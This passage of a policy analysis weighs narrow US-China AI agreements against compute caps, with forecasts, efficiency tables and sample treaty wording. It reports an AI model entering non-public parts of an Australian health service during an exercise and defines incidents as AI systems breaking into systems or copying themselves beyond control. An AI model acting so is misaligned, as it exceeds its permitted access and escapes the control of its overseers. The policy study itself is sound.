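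The same group's dates have moved a lot before. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for a fully automated programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the original scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's jump from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

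Other forecasters allow more time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical of the new forecasts. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose middle estimates for AI automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033, though those estimates predate this year's evidence. If 2033 is right, governments could complete two steps at the speed of the early ozone treaty, but they would not have time for talks as long as those on HFCs, which built on an established treaty. Even if the dangerous systems did not arrive until 2040, talks as slow as those on chemical weapons might not finish in time.

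The ozone intervals are also a generous comparison, because the United States and China have nothing for AI like that treaty's expert panels and binding votes. Their AI talks have recently moved much faster than any treaty in the table, though, with new understandings in September and November. Those came quickly because they required so little. Scher and colleagues' 120-day deadline for a chip register suggests that some of the technical work could also go quickly, but only after both governments had agreed to it.

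### A fixed cap loosens every year

Delay has another cost. Developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a better model each year. Researchers account for this with "effective compute", which multiplies the operations in a run by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. For a run at the cap:

effective compute = cap × (yearly gain in efficiency)^years

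If efficiency triples every year, the same cap permits 27 times as much effective compute after three years. The largest legal run would then be equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at today's efficiency, well above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act treats a model as a systemic risk.

A tripling is still close to the middle of current estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a gain of 3.22 times a year. This estimate is based on how fast the price of running openly released models fell at a fixed score on a test of hard science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. At that rate, the cap would permit 33 times as much effective compute after three years. The plausible range is 1.54 to 6.75 times a year, which would put the three-year figure between about 4 and 308. The paper also cites a measurement from training, where the compute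 needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

Some estimates of algorithmic progress are much lower or higher. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6 times a year when training data and model size are held constant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the figure could be ten or more, and that better data may account for most of the gain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on a comparison of the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

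| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the same cap permits after three years | Time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4 times as much | 9.8 years |
| 2.7 times | 20 times | 4.7 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| 3.22 times | 33 times | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 2 years |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 1.1 years |

A hundredfold gain would largely defeat the draft by Scher and colleagues, because a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the largest runs at about that size at the start of the year.

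Gundlach's figure is probably too low for judging a cap, because a limit on compute would leave developers free to improve their data. The estimate of 60 also calls for some caution, because it depends on subjective weights and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft ban. Some of the most efficient small models may also have learned from the output of larger ones, and a cap would prevent anyone from training new large models. A figure near 3 seems a reasonable working assumption for past progress.

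The gains may not arrive steadily. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, attributes most of them to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on. The gains were also much larger for big training runs than for small ones. A cap might therefore hold for a few years and then fail quickly after one discovery, leaving governments little time to respond.

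Automated AI research may also speed up the cap's erosion. If the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues infer applied fully to efficiency, a 3.22-fold yearly gain would become about 7.3-fold. The cap would then permit about 390 times as much after three years. This estimate is speculative because the acceleration comes from one company and covers all of its progress, not just efficiency.

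Governments could keep lowering the cap to compensate. Under a yearly review, like the one Miotti proposes, the cap would loosen by a factor of about 3.2 between meetings. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a proposal to review thresholds every couple of months, which would limit the loosening to about 20%. The veto in Scher and colleagues' draft is a serious weakness because the cap loosens if the United States and China do nothing, and either can stop the other from tightening it. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's planned CFC cut would take effect unless governments voted to stop it.

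Lowering the cap also means monitoring smaller computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that, with efficiency tripling each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. If this continued long enough, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Barnett concludes that governments would have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. At present, inspectors could interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people capable of that research, but interviews would achieve little if AI systems were doing the work. None of the five narrow deals prepares governments for that problem.

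### Would a crisis do more than small steps?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that gradual diplomacy can produce strong rules for AI. The United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and in their view better summits won't change that. A crisis might, because it can make inaction too harmful to accept and weaken the people who usually block change. They point to the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which brought agreement on safety rules that Cold War rivalry had blocked, and to the tougher banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. If they are right, governments that spend years on small AI agreements may get little from them until there is a crisis.

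But the best reply also comes from Wilkinson and colleagues, who find that crises mostly speed up the use of existing institutions and rarely create new ones from nothing. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff, data and legal powers to act, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators today, grew out of an earlier forum. After Chernobyl, governments could negotiate at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was almost thirty years old.

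WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people out of their computers, shows what can happen without such an institution. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted hospitals across Britain. Britain then reorganised its own response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed. Wilkinson and colleagues blame this on the lack of an international body with the authority or a plan to act.

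An existing institution isn't enough to produce common rules, though. The World Health Organization had an emergency committee and a response plan when COVID-19 appeared, and governments still acted separately. A crisis is most likely to produce common rules when it hurts all the major powers at once and they agree on the cause, as they largely did in the 2008 financial crisis. An AI accident might damage only one country. If an American model shut down part of China's power grid, Chinese leaders might well treat it as an attack, and their first response could be to retaliate.

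The response to Chernobyl also suggests that a crisis can produce agreements on sharing information faster than agreements on safety. Governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents within five months, but took until 1994 to adopt one on reactor safety. The response to the AI attacks of summer 2026 fits this pattern so far, since the first result between the United States and China was a channel for reporting incidents. Even with strong institutions in place, the United States took 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed to enact its main banking reform, only a little less time than the fastest ozone step took.

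For AI, the crisis could also come too late for a compute cap to help. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run a finished one. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, and no country could prove it had deleted every copy. Barnett rates a government's refusal of inspections as reversible, the spread of untracked chips as hard to reverse, and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

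A crisis is therefore a poor substitute for the early work on data centres. Leaders might accept inspectors within days of a crisis, but the inspectors still wouldn't know where the chips are. Even on Scher and colleagues' schedule, a full register would take another four months, and smuggled chips could take much longer to find.

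## When is a narrow AI deal worth signing, and how should it be written?

A channel for incident warnings would be useful even if no frontier limit ever followed. A narrow deal can therefore be worth signing even if it makes a limit slightly less likely. Let B be the deal's direct benefit and V the value of a frontier limit, measured in the same units. The deal is worth signing if

B + V × (chance of a limit with the deal − chance without it) > 0

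Suppose the deal's benefit (B) is 2, the value of the broader limit (V) is 100, and the chance of getting that limit without the deal is 10%. If the deal lowers that chance to 8%, the expected loss is 100 × 0.02 = 2, which cancels the benefit. The deal is therefore worth signing only if the chance stays above 8%. The largest acceptable fall is B ÷ V, so it shrinks as the limit becomes more important. Someone who put V at 1,000 would reject the same deal if it lowered the chance by more than 0.2 percentage points.

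Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely, but the deal's value under the rule depends heavily on the assumed alternative. In the earlier example, the chances were 5% if talks lapse, 8% after a narrow deal and 12% if negotiators pursue a compute cap directly. With the same B and V, the deal is worth 5 to someone who expects the talks to lapse and −2 to someone who expects negotiators to pursue the cap.

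Delay also changes the answer, because a limit that arrives later prevents less harm. The table assumes that a limit loses 10 of its 100 units of value for each year of delay. The last two rows are for someone who thinks a limit would do harm and puts V at −50.

| Effect of the deal | Expected value of the limit without the deal | With the deal | Total value of the deal, with B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
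| Chance falls from 10% to 8% | 10 | 8% × 100 = 8 | 0 |
| Chance stays at 10%, but the limit comes two years later | 10 | 10% × 80 = 8 | 0 |
| Chance rises to 12%, but the limit comes two years later | 10 | 12% × 80 = 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance stays at 10%, but the limit comes too late to help | 10 | 0 | −8 |
| Chance falls to 8%, and a limit would do harm | −5 | 8% × −50 = −4 | 3 |
| Chance rises to 16%, and a limit would do harm | −5 | 16% × −50 = −8 | −1 |

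In the third row, the deal makes a limit more likely, but the two-year delay outweighs that gain, so the deal is worth signing only for its direct benefit.

### The case for stopping at narrow rules

If a frontier limit would do more harm than good, a narrow deal that acts as a ceiling is worth more than its direct benefit, because it makes such a limit less likely (fifth row of the table).

President Trump is the most powerful person who takes this view. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the argument doesn't depend on rivalry with China. More capable AI could bring better medicines and faster economic growth, and a general limit would delay these benefits along with the dangers. A rule against using AI to make pathogens wouldn't restrict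 cancer research, while a cap on training compute would restrict both and might still miss a small model that is good at biology. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, supports a limit but accepts that broad restrictions would give up some of AI's potential benefits.

Others want to keep the talks narrow for practical reasons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two governments exchange technical advice and avoid anything like arms control negotiations. The talks would cover shared problems such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI for weapons, and unreliable systems, but not export controls or access to American models. Someone who wants a limit on frontier AI could still agree with this approach if they think asking for one now would end the talks.

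Earlier talks give this some support. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that the US and China can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something practical from it. One of their models is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from both countries meet to discuss safety at sea. But even narrow talks can break down. China cancelled these meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

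The case for narrow rules is strongest when the danger comes from people using AI for something governments can name and forbid, and weaker when a model causes harm that nobody asked for. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. EconoTimes reports that the model did this during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. A rule about how customers may use a finished model would not have covered that exercise.

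Many people will be unsure whether a limit would do good or harm. Someone who gives a 60% chance that V is 100 and a 40% chance that it is −50 should use the weighted average, which is 40. With B still at 2, that person could accept a deal that lowers the chance of a limit by up to five percentage points.

### Clauses that help an agreement grow

Those who want a frontier limit can try to improve a narrow deal's wording instead of opposing the deal. A scheduled review is probably the easiest clause to get. The Montreal Protocol required an assessment at least every four years, so no government had to use its influence to reopen the subject. When the parties tightened the cap on HCFCs in 1995, their *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* cited these assessments as the basis.

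Four years is far too long to wait for the first review of an AI agreement. If training efficiency triples every year, a fixed compute threshold will allow 81 times as much effective compute by then. With a review every six months, the increase before the first review is only about 1.7 times. Reviews also need qualified staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, an endorsement by two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

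Two countries can't adjust an agreement by majority vote, which helped the ozone treaty a great deal, because either one can block a majority. The nearest substitute is a rule that a change proposed by a joint technical group takes effect after a set time unless either government objects. Each side keeps its veto but has to use it openly and give a reason. If objections become routine, the rule achieves nothing. An agreement with more members could use majority votes, though a large country that lost one might leave.

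A duty to continue negotiating needs a deadline and a specific document to produce. The promise in Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention had neither. If each side has to present a draft text within a year, everyone can see whether it did. But a government that wants the talks to fail can still present a draft it knows the other side will reject.

An exemption that lapses unless a test is met puts the burden on whoever wants to keep it. For example, an agreement on incident warnings could leave out military systems until the end of 2028 and extend the exemption only if the two armed forces have a working channel of their own by then. Generals who want to stay exempt would have to get that channel running. But if both governments like the exemption, they can renew it anyway. Loose wording is another weakness. In the EU's review of CORSIA, the words "as appropriate" let the Commission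 respond to a failed test with a partial measure. A numerical test and a fixed consequence leave less room for this.

A clause that expressly permits stricter measures, like the one in the ozone treaty, will seldom lead a rival to act first, but officials who oppose a compute cap can't easily say that it would conflict with the agreement. Explicitly ruling out exclusivity from the start is safer than just leaving out an exclusivity clause, because members can add one later, as ICAO's members did by passing resolutions about CORSIA.

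Reserving some benefits for members can draw more countries into an agreement, as the ozone treaty's trade bans did. Members of an AI agreement might share methods for testing models or help one another trace attacks. They should also share urgent warnings with non-members, because a model that spreads through an outsider's networks can reach everyone else from there. Existing members may want to exclude new ones to keep a valuable benefit to themselves. The agreement could address this by admitting any state that accepts its duties, without the unanimous consent that the Council of Europe's convention on AI requires for outsiders.

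### Sample wording for an incident agreement

In September 2026 the White House and the Chinese government each described the new incident channel in a single sentence, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American sentence refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents", and neither defines an incident. If American officials came to read "SI" (super intelligence) as meaning only systems more capable than today's, they could decide that nothing had to be reported yet. Defining an incident by what happened would avoid an argument about the name.

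The draft terms in *Incident reporting* give each government 48 hours to send a short summary of an AI incident through an existing secure contact, covering the model, the failure, its effects and whether it has been contained. Because the two countries distrust each other, the draft recommends voluntary, confidential reports that carry no penalty. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* also recommends a voluntary channel, which officials would use routinely between emergencies. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, add that the definition of an incident should cover patterns of incidents and that it must be clear who has access to which data.

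A purely voluntary channel has one serious flaw. If China hears nothing for six months, it can't tell whether there were no incidents or the United States chose not to report them. A regular statement, sent even when there is nothing to report, largely solves this because a government that wanted to hide an incident would have to lie about it. An agreement that combined these ideas with the clauses above could read:

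1. An incident is an event in which an AI system, outside its developer's control, enters a computer system in another country without permission, interrupts an essential service for more than an hour, or copies itself to outside computers. Smaller events with a common cause count together as one incident.
2. Each party will notify the other within 48 hours of learning of an incident. The notice will identify the system, describe the failure and its effects, and say whether the developer has contained it. A notice is confidential and does not admit fault.
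3. Each party will require developers to report incidents to it within 24 hours of discovering them.
4. Every month, contact officers will test the channel and exchange a list of incidents, even if the list is empty.
5. A joint technical group will review Article 1 every six months. If the group recommends a broader definition, it takes effect after 60 days unless a party objects in writing and gives reasons. A narrower definition requires both parties' written consent.
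6. Within twelve months, each party will present a draft agreement on testing advanced models before release. If those talks fail, Articles 1 to 5 remain in force.
7. Either party may adopt stricter measures, alone or with others. This agreement does not settle whether to limit AI development, and neither party will cite it as a reason to refuse a limit.
8. Any state that accepts Articles 1 to 5 may join, and will receive the joint group's testing methods.
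9. This agreement lasts three years and renews automatically. A party may leave on four months' notice.

The Australian case would qualify under Article 1, so the United States would have to tell China about a break-in at an ally's health service. US officials might well resist that, and would certainly want to tell Australia first. The attack on Hugging Face, a New York company, would probably not qualify unless it reached computers abroad. The technical group could later recommend including attacks within one country, which would widen the agreement without another summit.

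The 48-hour deadline depends on Article 3. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. If American officials had to wait for such a report, they could notify China 17 days after the company discovered the problem and still meet their own deadline.

Article 6 goes against the advice to keep such channels narrow. Because some evidence supports that advice, the draft keeps the warnings going even if the talks on testing fail. The monthly test is also meant to strengthen the two countries' general habit of using hotlines in a crisis, which a 2024 Lawfare article argued an AI hotline could do.

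No one could enforce the promise in Article 7 not to cite the agreement as a reason to oppose a limit. It would still be useful because a senator or journalist could read it aloud to an official who broke it.

### How would a limit be loosened or ended?

A procedure that makes rules easy to tighten may also make them easy to loosen. Article 2 of the ozone treaty lets the parties add or remove chemicals from the lists, and the same majority can tighten or relax a schedule. The draft above deals with this by requiring both parties to consent to a narrower definition. But some loosening may be right, for instance if researchers find a reliable way to make advanced AI safe. Governments will also be warier of a rule that can only get stricter.

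Proposals to pause AI seldom specify what would end the pause. A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticizes a report by Anthropic for this omission. In the report, Anthropic accepted that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but specified none of them. The commentary says a pause without such conditions is "merely a deferral".

Finke looked for answers in nine earlier treaties, including the Montreal Protocol and several on nuclear weapons. None of them defines when its purpose has been achieved and the treaty can end. Their rules on ending mostly cover how an individual country can leave. Several nuclear treaties allow this after "extraordinary events" that threaten a country's supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation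 Treaty in 2003, though many governments still don't recognise that withdrawal. No country has left the ozone treaties.

Finke then graded seven types of condition for raising or ending a cap on training compute, shown in the table below, on four criteria. Accuracy is how well the condition shows that the risk has fallen. Verifiability is how easily everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom governments keep, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before. Finke would give accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

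| Condition for loosening or ending the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
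| A condition that governments agree later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety and preparedness is the most accurate condition for loosening the cap, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have loosened the cap too early.

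Incidents are easier to count. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors. An incident agreement between governments could supply better figures, so this narrow deal might help governments run a limit on frontier models. But someone who wanted to keep the limit could inflate the figures by causing incidents on purpose, and a year with few incidents under the limit wouldn't show that larger models would be safe.

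Finke recommends starting the cap at once and deciding later on the conditions for relaxing it. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. They would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention, although that treaty left the ozone controls themselves to a later protocol.

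A country could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, members would have time to respond. The period is short for a treaty, since only about 28% of the agreements in a study of 86 had a notice period of four months or less.

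The cap's weak point is that it ends after five years unless governments agree to extend it, so a government that wanted it gone would only have to refuse. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members could be enough, which would help if no single power in that group had a veto. A safer default would keep the cap in place until the members agreed on conditions and let individual governments withdraw, though fewer might sign that version. The default matters less for a narrow deal such as an incident channel, because governments can set up a lapsed channel again but can't untrain a model that was trained after a cap ended.

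### Would governments sign a deal that is meant to grow?

A government that fears a frontier limit may refuse a small agreement because of clauses that could lead to one. Those clauses are worth including only if they raise the chance of a limit enough to outweigh the risk of losing the deal. Suppose there is an 80% chance that both governments would sign a plain incident agreement, which would not affect the chance of a limit. With B at 2, proposing it is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Now add clauses that would raise the chance of a limit by three percentage points if the agreement is signed. With V at 100, the signed agreement is worth 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5, so the stronger draft is better to propose if its chance of being signed is above 1.6 / 5, or 32%.

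By the same arithmetic, a government that opposes limits and puts V at −50 loses 1.5 from the added clauses. It should still accept them if it values the warnings at 2, but refuse if it values them at 1. Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails, but Bessent said in November that the need to deal with "new areas of risk management" will grow as the technology advances, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A six-monthly review fits easily with that statement. The promise not to cite the agreement against a limit would be much harder for this administration to accept, so negotiators could give it up first.

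An easy exit should also make growth clauses more acceptable, since a government that dislikes how the agreement develops can leave. But it can also threaten to leave whenever the technical group proposes something inconvenient. That threat is less credible if the government would lose something it uses. Negotiators therefore have a better chance of attaching growth clauses to the incident channel, which both governments asked for, than to a pledge on nuclear command that gives the governments little they didn't already have.
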